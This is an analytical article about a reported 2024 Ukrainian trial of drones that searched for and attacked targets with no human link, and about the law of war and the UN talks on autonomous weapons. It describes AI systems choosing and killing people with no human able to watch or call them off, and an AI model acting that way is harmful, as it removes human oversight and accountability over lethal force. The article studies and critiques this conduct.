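# Autonomous Drone Killings in Ukraine: The Laws of War and the UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons

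## What happened in the 2024 drone test, and what makes a weapon autonomous?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Governments, armies and campaigners have argued for more than a decade over whether to ban or restrict such weapons, mostly without a clear case of one killing anybody. On 10 June 2026, New Scientist reported what looked like such a case. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told the magazine that about two years earlier, ten small drones with no link to any operator had killed Russian soldiers near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, two towns in eastern Ukraine. European outlets and commentators responded that the law had not kept up with autonomous killing.

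That law is international humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war or the law of armed conflict. It limits how armies fight, and it binds both sides no matter who started the war. Russia and Ukraine have both joined Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and contains the main written rules on attacks in wars between states. Attackers may aim only at fighters and military objectives (distinction). They must do everything feasible to verify their targets and spare civilians (precautions), and they must hold back if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage (proportionality). They may not attack soldiers who are out of the fight (hors de combat) because they have surrendered or been wounded. Soldiers still in the fight are lawful targets, so the deaths that Kokhanovskyy described were not unlawful merely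 because a machine picked the victims. The protocol does not mention autonomous weapons.

States discuss whether to write binding rules on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols ban or restrict particular weapons, such as landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The parties took up autonomous weapons in 2014, and since 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts has handled most of the discussions. The CCW decides by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal that all the others support. The talks had still produced no binding rules by August 2026, as the researcher Gerald Mako wrote in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026).

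### The test as Kokhanovskyy described it

Kokhanovskyy runs the drone company Aero Center and spoke to New Scientist at a press event held by the Ukrainian embassy in London, according to SOFX's *Ukraine's AI-Powered Terminator Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control*. Glavnoe.in.ua's *No operator and no communication* reports that a Ukrainian military unit carried out the trial. The unit launched ten quadcopters, which are ordinary small drones with four rotors. They followed their programming for three to five kilometres to a designated section of the front. *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians* (2026), from the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, puts the flight at about ten minutes.

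On arrival, the drones switched to what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode". An onboard AI model began searching for targets, and the drones attacked what it found. Nobody could watch or stop the attacks. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying "There is no connection to the drone at all" and "everything it sees will be killed." Mako writes that the drones cut their communications link, which would suggest that they had one at the start. The other outlets don't mention this, but it matters because, with a link, someone might have been able to call the drones back on the way.

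Afterwards the unit sent ordinary piloted drones to inspect the area and found, in Kokhanovskyy's words, "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Glavnoe.in.ua quotes him as saying "we never implemented it more widely", and dev.ua reports that he attributed this to existing restrictions.

None of these accounts describes what the AI model could tell apart. "Everything" might mean everything the software recognised as a soldier or a military vehicle, or anything that looked like a person or a car, which would make the drone a very different weapon.

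### How good is the evidence?

Every report of the test goes back to Kokhanovskyy, who was not there, by his own account as reported by Glavnoe.in.ua. His exact connection to the drones is also uncertain. Tom's Hardware calls him a "drone maker and technology supplier". In *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, the aviation journalist Russ Niles treats the aircraft as belonging to Kokhanovskyy's company. But according to PCWPlus.hu's Hungarian report, *Ukrajna már két éve tesztelte a teljesen önállóan ölő harci drónokat*, his present company took no part, though he has first-hand information about the project. Most likely, he knows well what the drones were built to do but has only heard from other people what they actually did.

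He also has something to sell. An early write-up, Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), mentions that Kokhanovskyy is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones that need a human only at the last step, and that he wants Ukraine to relax its rules on autonomous targeting. A story about drones that hunt by themselves could help with both. But he told it at his own government's press event, even though the government's stated policy forbids AI to make the final attack on people. The result he claimed, a truck, is also modest, and someone inventing a success would probably have claimed more.

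The evidence for the deaths is the weakest part of the account. There was no video from the drones, so nobody saw them attack. Somebody looked at the area later, saw bodies and a wrecked truck, and concluded that the quadcopters were responsible. That may well be right, but artillery, mines and piloted drones were killing soldiers on that stretch of front all the time. Ruling them out would require pictures of the same ground just before the launch, or drone wreckage next to the dead, and none of the coverage mentions either. Kokhanovskyy's published quotations also don't include where the soldiers were in relation to the truck. If they were in or beside it, the software may have attacked a vehicle and killed the people around it, which would be less new than a machine picking out a human being.

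*The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), from the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group that follows the fighting, collects complaints from drone developers. In the summer of 2024 the head of one Ukrainian manufacturer blamed weak guidance algorithms for slow progress. As late as May 2025 another developer called the technology "raw" and said that quadcopters had particular trouble getting within range of a target, and that the cameras on small attack drones could not recognise targets 500 metres away. One would expect ten such drones to hit very little. The complaints do not make the test implausible, though, because a drone that attacks whatever it comes across does not need to tell targets apart nearly as well as one that has to find a particular tank.

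Kyiv has not confirmed the test and is unlikely to, according to Mako. Niles notes that military officials did not answer the magazine's questions. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) reports that a Ukrainian commander said his own pilots use only semi-autonomous drones, but this is weak evidence about what a different unit tried years before.

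The claim became more definite as others repeated it. Kokhanovskyy's "couple" of soldiers became two in Niles's version and "several" in dev.ua's, perhaps through translation. Small Wars Journal wrote in its first report that the manufacturer "has confirmed" the killings, although the manufacturer was the source of the claim. By 11 June, an AI-written entry in a public database of AI incidents, the OECD's *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (2026), described the test as the "first confirmed instance" of AI systems causing deaths in combat. The Oxford Internet Institute (2026) lists the original article under the headline *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time*, which also has no qualifier. All of these reports rely on the same interview.

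The date of the test is also uncertain. Kokhanovskyy said "about two years ago", Niles gives 2024, and Mako gives "around mid-2024", but Glavnoe.in.ua and SOFX place the test during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. Ukraine's large counteroffensive, which included heavy fighting around Bakhmut, began in June 2023 and had petered out by the end of that year. In mid-2024 the Russians were attacking, towards Chasiv Yar. So either "counteroffensive" means a local counterattack in 2024, or the test took place in 2023 and "about two years" is closer to three. The test is usually called "the 2024 test", but no published source settles the question, so the year is best treated as approximate.

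This is a plausible account from a well-placed person with an interest in the subject. It is decent evidence that a Ukrainian unit launched such drones, but much weaker evidence that the drones killed anyone.

### From piloted drone to autonomous weapon

Whether the ten quadcopters count as autonomous weapons depends on the definition, and none is universally accepted. The UN's disarmament office acknowledges this, InternetUA reports, although experts in Geneva have been drafting a definition. The most widely quoted one comes from the US Department of Defense, whose Directive 3000.09 covers systems that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, points out in *Defining Autonomy* (2026) that this test concerns the human's role in targeting, not what the machine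 is made of.

Suppose a Russian army truck is parked under some trees four kilometres from a Ukrainian drone team.

People carry out every step of an attack with a piloted drone. CSIS counts three to six people for a single attack by a first-person-view drone, which a pilot flies by watching live video from its camera. One person flies, another watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer prepares the explosive, and a commander decides whether to strike. The pilot steers until impact, so if the video cuts out two hundred metres short of the target, the attack usually fails.

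A semi-autonomous drone takes over part of this work. The pilot flies towards the trees, sees the truck on the screen and marks it. Onboard software stores an image of the truck and steers the drone towards it, even if the truck drives off or the radio link fails. An earlier CSIS study of Ukraine, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, reported that drones could recognise a target from about one kilometre away on average in combat, and from two in good conditions. Once the link has failed, nobody can call the drone off, just as nobody can call back a shell after firing it. It matters more that a person looked at this truck and chose it. The software can still make mistakes. The Institute for the Study of War describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment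 and hit a pile of debris.

The team launching an autonomous weapon system doesn't need to know that the truck exists. They choose an area, perhaps with a time limit and a list of target types, and launch the drone. The software attacks when it finds something that resembles what its makers trained it to find. If the army truck left ten minutes ago and a different truck has parked in its place, the drone will attack that one, provided the resemblance is close enough. People decide on the area and the type of target, but nobody decides to attack that particular truck or those particular people.

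In a halfway arrangement, the software chooses the target and a person watches and can veto the choice. Military writers call this having a human "on the loop", as opposed to "in the loop", where nothing happens until the person approves. Under the American definition, a weapon with a human on the loop is still autonomous, because it will attack if the person does nothing. In the 2024 test, no one could veto the drones' choices.

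A weapon does not have to be sophisticated to be autonomous. In March 2025, after dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and with manufacturers, CSIS concluded that autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield", although the test had supposedly taken place the year before. The two claims are compatible because CSIS defined autonomy as the ability to accomplish goals in complex and unpredictable surroundings with little or no supervision. A quadcopter that flies to a set place and dives at whatever it detects falls well short of that definition but is still an autonomous weapon. It is also quite possible that nobody mentioned the test to the interviewers. CSIS uses the word inconsistently even within a single paper. *Defining Autonomy* first states that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on the drone itself, with Russia's V2U drone coming closest, and later that Russia "is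 already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine".

### Why jamming pushes both armies along

A piloted drone depends on a radio link that carries video to the pilot and commands back to the drone. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies, so the pilot loses the video and the controls at the same time. Jamming is everywhere on this front, and it is the main reason both armies want drones that can operate without a pilot for at least part of the flight.

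CSIS reported that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful strikes from around 10 to 20 percent to around 70 to 80 percent, so that a team could use one or two drones on a target that had needed eight or nine. The study relied on interviews with people who make and use the drones, and "success" could mean landing within a reasonable radius of the target. Its figures are also hard to reconcile with what some developers told the press. Even a much smaller gain would help an army that is short of both drones and pilots.

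This explains the step from piloted to semi-autonomous drones. The further step, to drones that find their own targets, follows from where the jammers are placed. The manufacturer who complained in 2024 about guidance algorithms also said, according to the Institute for the Study of War, that the Russians were placing their jammers along the front line rather than beside the things they wanted to protect. If the link fails soon after launch, locking onto a target doesn't help, because the drone loses contact before the pilot can see a target and mark it. A drone that has to cross several kilometres without contact must either follow a route to a fixed point or find its own target when it arrives. The 2024 test used the second approach, with no link at all.

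Ukraine also has reason to automate because Russia has more soldiers. CSIS found broad agreement among Ukrainian officials that machines should replace people in direct combat wherever possible. Those officials still wanted a human to make the decision to attack.

Both armies also got around jamming without autonomy, by using drones that trail a hair-thin fibre-optic cable. Radio jammers cannot affect the cable, and the pilot keeps full control. Russian forces used these drones to great effect from mid-2024, while the machine-vision projects on both sides were struggling. The cable may be a temporary solution. An article in War Room (2025), a publication of the US Army War College, reported that countermeasures were already in development and that AI targeting was the next phase. As of March 2026, however, the KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026) still described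 military AI as "mainly human-in-the-loop", even while it recommended guidance modules that keep drones effective under jamming. AI-enhanced drones were also a small share of the total at first. Ukraine began buying 10,000 of them in 2024, a year in which it built nearly two million drones of all kinds.

Russia seems to have gone further. In May 2025 a Ukrainian radio-warfare expert described a Russian drone that flies in groups of up to six, reportedly detects, classifies and selects its own targets, and can strike without an operator's authorisation. Russian forces were said to be launching 30 to 50 of them a day. If that is accurate, it matters more than a single Ukrainian trial, though it drew far less attention. A later CSIS study, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, describes Russia as moving incrementally towards autonomous decisions, especially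 near the front.

### The earlier firsts

The 2024 test is at least the third event that people have described as the first killing, or the first attack, by an autonomous weapon.

In March 2021 the UN panel of experts that monitors the arms embargo on Libya reported on fighting there the year before. Forces of the Tripoli government had pursued the retreating troops of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander, with drones that included the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter carrying an explosive charge. The panel called the Kargu-2 a lethal autonomous weapon and wrote that such systems could attack without a data link to their operator. It described what the drone was programmed to do, but did not show that any particular Kargu-2 had attacked in that mode or attribute any particular death to one. Newspapers around the world still took the report to describe the first time a robot had decided to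 kill. The manufacturer, STM, denied that the drone could choose and attack a target without an operator's command.

The second claim dates from 2023, when reports said that Ukrainian attack drones were finding and striking targets without human help. This time the claim came from the side using the weapon. According to dev.ua, the drones attacked vehicles, not infantry. How much that matters is debatable, because military vehicles usually have people in them, and software that targets tanks will kill their crews. But nobody said at the time that anyone had died.

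Kokhanovskyy's account adds what both of these lacked, a named person in the Ukrainian arms industry who says that the autonomy was deliberate and that it killed soldiers, but it contains no evidence that an outsider could examine. A more recent case may provide some. On 6 July 2026 a small winged Russian drone, apparently heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, crashed into a wall, and its debris killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators have examined the wreckage of that drone and others, and they believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026).

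## What did commentators and officials say in June and July 2026?

Mariarosaria Taddeo, an ethicist and professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, made the first outside comment in the New Scientist article. Over the following weeks, newspapers, technology sites and military writers covered the story in at least six languages, and the UN human rights chief told governments that lethal autonomous weapons had become a reality.

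Many commentators and officials thought that machines had begun to kill before the law was ready, but they meant different things. Some wrote that no law applies to such weapons. Others asked whether Ukraine had broken the law that does apply, worried that nobody would be held responsible for the deaths, or complained that diplomats were too slow. The coverage often treated these claims as one, even though each needs its own evidence and Ukraine cannot have broken the law if no law applied.

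### How one man's claim hardened

Headline writers were the first to present the killings as certain. On the Swiss news site Watson, Toggweiler, in *Ukraine*, reported as fact that a Ukrainian unit had killed Russian soldiers with autonomous drones and destroyed a truck. *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026), published by the Lithuanian daily Lrytas on 12 June, had a headline about a turning point in warfare and a first in history. It mentioned only further down that Kokhanovskyy had not been present and that no recording showed the drones attacking. Glavnoe.in.ua, writing in Ukrainian, stated in its headline that the drones had killed people, but wrote in the summary underneath that they might have. *Pour la première fois, des drones entièrement autonomes de l'armée ukrainienne*, on the French site Developpez.com, went further, with a headline about Ukraine delegating decisions over human life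 to AI. This presents one experiment as a standing practice, though Kokhanovskyy said the army had never extended it.

American writers made similar changes. Wilkins wrote in *Autonomous Robots Confirmed to Have Killed Human Soldiers*, on the technology site Futurism, that this was the "first confirmed death" caused by a fully autonomous robot weapon. The staff of Small Wars Journal, like Niles, changed the "couple" of dead soldiers to exactly two.

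The National Interest's *Ukraine’s Drones Can Now Kill Without a Human in the Loop* (2026) makes a more serious change. It opens with a drone developer's announcement, but two paragraphs later it says "the Ukrainian military" has revealed the weapon. The military had revealed nothing. An army's admission about its own conduct would be much stronger evidence than a businessman's account of a test he did not attend, and it would make Ukraine's government answerable for the details.

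Some writers were more careful. PCWPlus.hu, writing in Hungarian, presented the killings as the drone maker's claim. In *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, Craig S. Smith called the test a dramatic escalation and an erosion of human control, but added "if accurate". The article's subtitle, however, states that such attacks have "already happened".

Péter Marton, who teaches international relations at Corvinus University in Budapest, disputed the "first time" in the headlines. In *Lethal, autonomous weapons use in Ukraine / Halálos, autonóm fegyverhasználat Ukrajnában*, a post in English and Hungarian, Marton noted that the 2023 attacks on vehicles may already have killed soldiers and argued that the new element in 2024 was the direct targeting of people. Marton also disagreed with experts who had denied that the Turkish drones in Libya were really autonomous, because they seemed to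 confuse autonomy with sentience. The name "Terminator mode" encourages the same confusion. A spam filter selects messages to discard without being aware of anything, and a drone can select a target in the same way.

More than two months after the first headlines called fully autonomous drone attacks "confirmed", international officials still did not treat them as confirmed. On 25 August the head of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) joined UN Secretary-General António Guterres in appealing for rules on autonomous weapons. UNOG Newsroom's *Autonomous weapon controls*, from the UN's press service in Geneva, described the reports of fully autonomous drones in battle as "unconfirmed". Guterres called the world "dangerously close" to letting machines target humans autonomously, which implies that he did not think it had happened yet. An AFP report on the appeal in Al-Monitor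 (2026) cited experts who knew of no confirmed use of fully autonomous weapons directly against people.

On 24 August, Pricop (2026) reported on the debate started by a Russian drone strike that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. The Romanian article, *Peste câțiva ani, vom trăi într-un film Terminator* (a quotation meaning "In a few years, we will be living in a Terminator film"), describes the drone as completely controlled by AI in its headline but as guided by AI in its summary. If AI only guided the drone, a person may have chosen the target.

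Loose reporting of this kind can affect policy. Gerald Mako argued in Small Wars Journal in August that disputed and even misunderstood claims have shaped military doctrine, purchasing and diplomacy before anyone settled the facts. A general staff that believes the other side already has autonomous weapons may order its own without waiting for proof.

### Four complaints about the law

The staff of Small Wars Journal came closest to claiming that no law applies. On 12 June they wrote that the UN wanted a ban because "no binding international law actually exists to address" autonomous weapons. This is true in the sense that no treaty deals specifically with these weapons, but a reader could easily take it to mean that an army may use them as it likes. In fact, the rules on distinction, precautions and proportionality cover attacks with any weapon. *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of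 Battlefield AI?*, published in August by the state-backed Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, says more accurately that states have agreed no binding instrument "specifically governing" autonomous weapons.

Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, started from the opposite position, that existing law governs the test and that Ukraine may have broken it. In *Autonomous Lethal Drones / Autonóm, halálos drónok*, a reply to Marton, Sari first advised readers to be skeptical of the story. Sari found it odd that an army would test a weapon without collecting data on its performance, and that the drones carried live explosives if the aim was to show that they could navigate and find targets.

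Both doubts have fairly ordinary answers. A drone with no link destroys any recording it has made when it blows up on its target, and a unit in battle has little reason to send ten unarmed drones at the enemy. It is still strange that nobody had a piloted drone watching from above, since the unit evidently had some and used them afterwards.

Taking the story at face value, Sari identified three possible violations. The unit may have failed in its duty to verify targets, because it launched the drones before anyone had chosen any. It may have fought on the basis that there would be no survivors, if the software could not recognise a soldier who was trying to surrender. In that case, launching the drones could have been unlawful even if no soldier tried to surrender. And the drones may have been unable to avoid attacks that would do excessive damage to civilian property. All three depend on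 what the software could recognise, which Kokhanovskyy did not explain, so Sari reached no verdict.

Sari also rejected the assumption that the drones needed to be able to tell soldiers from civilians. If the people launching them had made sure that no civilians were in the area, they had drawn that distinction themselves. Marton thought this was realistic for parts of the front, where a drone might find only military targets to a depth of 40 or 50 kilometres. But in towns some civilians always stay, even through months-long sieges. Neither knew which kind of area the drones had searched.

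The Small Wars Journal staff only asked whether the programmer, the commander or the government would be responsible for a machine's choice. In August, Mako added the manufacturer to the list and thought that autonomy made it less clear who was accountable, but also wrote that commanders remain legally responsible for the systems they use. These statements are consistent if the difficulty is mainly one of proof. A drone without a data link leaves no operator's log or video, so investigators may know whom to hold responsible but be unable to show what happened, as in the 2024 test.

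The complaint about slow diplomacy is the easiest to support. The Small Wars Journal staff wrote that technology was ahead of the law, and Mako wrote that diplomacy had fallen behind technology. Twelve years after the first UN talks on these weapons, states had still not agreed on binding rules. Mako blamed mainly the United States, China and Russia, which want to keep their freedom of action. But slow negotiations do not prove a gap in the law, and they would matter much less if the existing rules are sufficient, as some governments maintain.

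### Was the UN human rights chief answering the test?

On 15 June, five days after the New Scientist article, Volker Türk presented his annual report to the UN Human Rights Council in Geneva. He said the UN had warned for many years against developing lethal autonomous weapons, and added, "This reality is now upon us." His remark could naturally be read as a response to the news from Ukraine.

The speech gives little support to that reading. In the transcript in UNOG Newsroom's *HRC 62* (2026), Türk's passage on drones is about the killing of civilians and does not mention Kokhanovskyy, the test or any other attack by an autonomous weapon. Türk's office had documented more than 1,000 civilians killed by drone strikes in Sudan between January and May. In Ukraine it had verified more than 7,000 civilians killed or injured by all weapons in the first five months of the year, and Türk spoke of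 relentless drone attacks there. He then named the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Gaza, Israel, Lebanon and Myanmar as other places where drones were creating "a new circle of hell". The recent news may have prompted the sentence about autonomous weapons, but Türk was responding to drone warfare in general, most of which is directed by people.

His demands were also fairly general. He wanted states to consider the moral and legal questions, agree on a common approach that protects civilians, and "update legal frameworks to require human control and ensure accountability" (UN, *OHCHR / TÜRK GLOBAL UPDATE*). *UN calls for drone regulation in conflict zones* (Ford, 2026), published by the German broadcaster DW, made them more specific. It referred to "autonomous weapons systems such as drones" and reported that Türk had called for a treaty on unmanned drones like those on chemical weapons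 and cluster bombs. Türk did praise the landmine treaty earlier in the speech, and credited it with helping to cut casualties by more than 75 percent, but he did not call for a drone treaty in his passage on drones.

Treating drones and autonomous weapons as the same thing obscures the limits of requiring human control. That requirement would not protect civilians in Sudan if people already control the drones that kill them. Deliberate attacks on civilians are illegal with any weapon, and in those cases the existing law needs to be enforced.

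Türk did respond to a particular case of reported autonomous killing on 7 September, but it was the Russian one. According to Global Issues' *AI* (2026), which carried a UN News article, he told the council that he was "horrified" by reports that fully autonomous Russian drones had killed three Ukrainians. He now joined calls for an "urgent prohibition" of weapons that can take lives without human involvement, a more definite position than his appeal in June. Emma Farge of Reuters noted that the news agency had not verified the reports. Both articles date the deaths to August, but the drone crashed on 6 July and the news coverage came in August. The UN News article also says that Ukraine has reportedly tested such weapons, but does not attribute the remark to Türk.

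This difference in treatment may reflect who was killed rather than bias. The Russian drone killed civilians, whereas the Ukrainian ones are supposed to have killed soldiers at the front, who were probably lawful targets. A human rights official has more reason to speak about civilian deaths. Still, the ban Türk supported would cover both the Russian and the Ukrainian drones.

### Ukraine's policy and its defenders

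Lrytas reported that the Ukrainian defence ministry did not answer questions about the test or the current legal position on fully autonomous weapons. Ukraine's account therefore comes mostly from its soldiers, arms industry and diplomacy. Mako wrote in Small Wars Journal that Ukraine's official position is that it does not field systems that can select and attack targets without human involvement, and that it has supported UN resolutions stressing the human role in the use of force.

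The commander quoted by InternetUA in June gave the same assurance for his own pilots. He said that people always make the key decisions, and that the military follows international humanitarian law and takes great care to prevent civilian casualties. By October, Ukraine was making growing use of drones that find a target by themselves, follow it and destroy it, according to *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA* from Radio Europa Liberă, Radio Free Europe's Romanian-language service. Ukrainian soldiers still insisted that people decided whether to attack. Both can be true if the drone proposes a target and waits for a person to approve it.

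The rule behind these assurances is unclear. Defence company sources at the embassy event in London said that the authorities prohibit AI in the final stage of engaging a target but allow it in many earlier stages, Lrytas reported. Read literally, that would outlaw the semi-autonomous drones that Ukrainian pilots use, because those drones need their software most in the last few hundred metres. UNITED24 Media reported, more plausibly, that the ministry's rules forbid fully autonomous operation and require a human to verify the target in the final stages. But in the same article, it reported that Ukraine has "no official policy or framework" for deploying AI-driven autonomous weapons. The ministry may have given units and manufacturers an instruction without publishing a policy, but that is a guess.

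The reports also do not include a date for the rule. If it was in force in 2024, the unit either had an exemption or broke it, and if it came later, the test may have been permitted. Kokhanovskyy said that the government was discussing with defence companies whether to relax the rule. Marton suspected that the story came out when it did because Ukraine expects to use much more autonomous AI. Marton's example was the campaign against Russian supply routes to Crimea, where AI steers drones onto moving targets at long range despite heavy jamming. There, though, the AI mostly helps drones hit targets, which does not require them to choose the targets.

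Some Ukrainians openly defended autonomous drones. In Komersant Ukrainian's *Ukrainian AI-powered drones are already selecting their own targets*, published on 24 June, the military expert and flight instructor Roman Svitan described "Terminator" as software that takes over when the drone loses contact with its operator. He argued that by then the drone is far beyond Ukrainian positions and has too little battery to return, so letting it attack does not endanger Ukrainian troops. In Kokhanovskyy's account, the drones instead switched mode when they reached a set area. Svitan's argument also leaves out civilians and soldiers who are trying to surrender. A drone that cannot return can still come down without attacking anyone, with only the drone lost.

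The aviation expert Konstantin Kryvolap conceded that giving AI the authority to use force would make no sense in peacetime, but said that in war it lets Ukraine strike despite jamming. Yevgeny Ievlev, a serviceman, said that unmanned technology had done much to offset Russia's advantage in numbers. These are serious military reasons to use machines that replace soldiers at the front and keep flying under jamming, and semi-autonomous drones already do part of this. The case for letting a machine choose whom to attack is narrower and depends on how often jamming cuts the link before a pilot can see a target.

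In August UNITED24 Media asked whether a country fighting for survival should have to justify using AI on the battlefield at all, a debate some regard as a peacetime luxury. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told the outlet that a country facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible", and that humanitarian law will always clash with this to some extent. His prediction is plausible, but it does not exempt Ukraine from the law, which binds both sides alike. Ukraine does not have to apologize for using AI, but it must be able to show that its attacks follow the rules.

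Hoskins was also sceptical of the safeguard Ukraine relies on, a human in the loop. He called it "a nonsensical argument", arguing that operators are almost always under pressure to defer to the speed and authority of the AI. If he is right, the assurances from Ukrainian soldiers are weaker than they sound, though even an operator who approves nearly everything might stop a drone that was about to hit an ambulance.

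## Can a drone that attacks everything in an area respect the rule of distinction?

A drone that attacks everything in an area can respect the rule of distinction if everything it might attack is a lawful target and the people who launch it have good grounds for believing so. Distinction is a duty of armies and their commanders, who can fulfil it by choosing the right place as well as the right target. Even where there are no civilians, nobody may attack soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and such soldiers turn up wherever there is fighting.

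### The rules that bind both armies

Protocol I governs wars between states, and RULAC's *International armed conflict in Ukraine*, an entry in an online database of armed conflicts, classifies the war in Ukraine as one. The United Nations (2024) lists Russia and Ukraine as parties, based on the Soviet Union's ratification in September 1989 and Ukraine's in January 1990. The Soviet Union made no reservations. In October 2019 Russia withdrew its advance acceptance of an international commission that investigates violations, according to the treaty record of the UN agency WIPO. The withdrawal makes Russian conduct harder to investigate but leaves every rule on attacks in force. The Government of Ukraine's *Information of Ukraine*, a 2026 report to the UN, describes a war crimes case in which the country's Supreme Court relied on the protocol's article about who is a civilian.

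Much of the protocol also exists as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. *Study on customary international humanitarian law* (Henckaerts, 2005) gives a numbered list of these rules. The table pairs them with the articles from the ICRC's *Additional Protocol I of 1977* that matter most for the 2024 test.

| Article of Protocol I | What it requires | Customary rule |
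|---|---|---|
| 48 | Always distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and attack only the military ones | 1 and 7 |
| 50(1) | If in doubt whether a person is a civilian, treat that person as one | None in the list |
| 51(4) | Make no indiscriminate attacks | 11 and 12; also 71, on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature |
| 52 | Attack an object only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage | 7 and 8 |
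| 40 | Do not order or threaten that there will be no survivors, or fight on that basis | 46 |
| 41 | Do not attack anyone who is hors de combat | 47 |

Enemy soldiers are lawful targets whether they are attacking, resting or driving a truck, but medics and chaplains in the same army are not. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. An attacker may therefore need to know both who a person is and what they are doing.

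An object can be a military objective because of its nature, like a Russian army truck, or because of its use, like a baker's van while it carries ammunition. If there is doubt about a house, a school or a church, Article 52 requires the attacker to presume that the enemy is not using it. Article 50 sets a broader presumption for people, under which anyone whose status is in doubt is considered a civilian. It does not define how much doubt is enough, but it can hardly mean the slightest uncertainty, because soldiers would then be unable to fire at anyone they did not know.

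### The case that the test was lawful

According to Kokhanovskyy, the unit sent the drones to a designated section of the front. If that section was a line of trenches full of Russian infantry, it was a military objective, and Article 52 lists location among the things that can make it one. Artillery crews shell trenches without seeing the soldiers in them, and this alone does not breach the rule of distinction.

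The definition of an indiscriminate attack also helps Ukraine. Article 51(4) covers attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective, attacks with weapons that cannot be directed at one, and attacks whose effects cannot be limited as the protocol requires. But in each case, the attack must also be of a kind that strikes military objectives and civilians or civilian objects "without distinction". If the area contains no civilians or civilian objects, the drones cannot mistake them for military objectives.

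Article 51(5) supports this reading. It prohibits a bombardment that treats several clearly separate military objectives as one, but only in a city, town, village or other area with a similar concentration of civilians. The drafters evidently accepted that attackers might treat a stretch of open front as one target.

If a unit launched the drone without checking for civilians and was lucky that none were there, it is fair to object that the attack's legality should not depend on luck. The objection is much weaker if the unit had watched the area and had good reason to think it was empty of civilians.

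A landmine is probably the closest familiar weapon, because it explodes under whoever sets it off without anyone deciding to attack that particular person or vehicle. Henckaerts gives mines a separate rule, number 81, which requires particular care to minimise their indiscriminate effects, rather than simply placing them under the ban on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. So a weapon that cannot distinguish a soldier from a farmer is not automatically unlawful under customary law, although many states have banned anti-personnel mines by treaty. The quadcopters had one clear advantage over mines, because a drone's battery runs out within a short time, whereas a mine can kill a child years later. Unlike mines, however, the drones moved around to search for people.

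The presumption of civilian status is less of an obstacle than it seems. A drone cannot apply the presumption, but the people who launch it can resolve any doubt beforehand about whether the people in the area are civilians. Sari made a similar argument about distinction generally. Mako wrote in Small Wars Journal that the law requires human judgment to assess distinction, and that fast data processing is no substitute. Ukraine could answer that its soldiers did exercise judgment by assessing the area instead of each person in it.

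The little that is known about the site fits this defence. A flight of three to five kilometres suggests that the drones searched at the front line or just behind it, where the fewest civilians remain. RULAC records that President Zelenskyy described nearby Bakhmut as completely destroyed in May 2023. The Zaporizhzhia strike took place in an inhabited city, so nobody could argue that civilians were absent there.

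### The case that it was unlawful

A ruined town can still have people in it. Frontliner's *The drone sees its target* (2026) reviewed UN figures for July 2026, when short-range drones killed at least 111 civilians in Ukraine and wounded 710, the highest monthly toll from such weapons since the full-scale invasion. Most of these casualties were near the front, where people still go to shops and doctors, and where anyone who wants to leave must travel on roads within range of the drones. The figures show how risky it is to assume that a front-line area is empty because most of its inhabitants have left, but they cover the whole front long after the test, so they are not evidence that anyone was near the ten quadcopters.

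The area also has to stay free of civilians until the drones strike. The drones flew for about ten minutes and then searched for an unknown time. If a family had driven into the area after the launch, nobody could have seen them or called off the attack. Distinction in this kind of attack therefore depends on the unit's most recent information about the area. The rules on precautions govern what the unit had to do beforehand to verify its targets.

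Even a commander who could prove there were no civilians within ten kilometres would have to consider wounded soldiers. Under Article 41, people are hors de combat if they are in the enemy's power, clearly express an intention to surrender, or are unconscious or otherwise incapacitated by wounds or sickness and therefore unable to defend themselves. In each case, they must also refrain from hostile acts and not try to escape. A wounded soldier who is still firing therefore remains a lawful target, but one who is unconscious does not.

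Ukraine's defenders can reply that a shell would also kill the unconscious man. Gunners who fire at a trench don't break Article 41 if they kill someone who passed out a minute earlier and they had no way of knowing. The article protects a person who "is recognized or who, in the circumstances, should be recognized" as hors de combat. The customary rule is narrower and mentions only people who "are recognized".

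Unlike the shell, which lands on the trench and harms whoever is there, the drone flies up to one person and explodes. If that person is unconscious, he seems very much to be "the object of attack", which Article 41 forbids.

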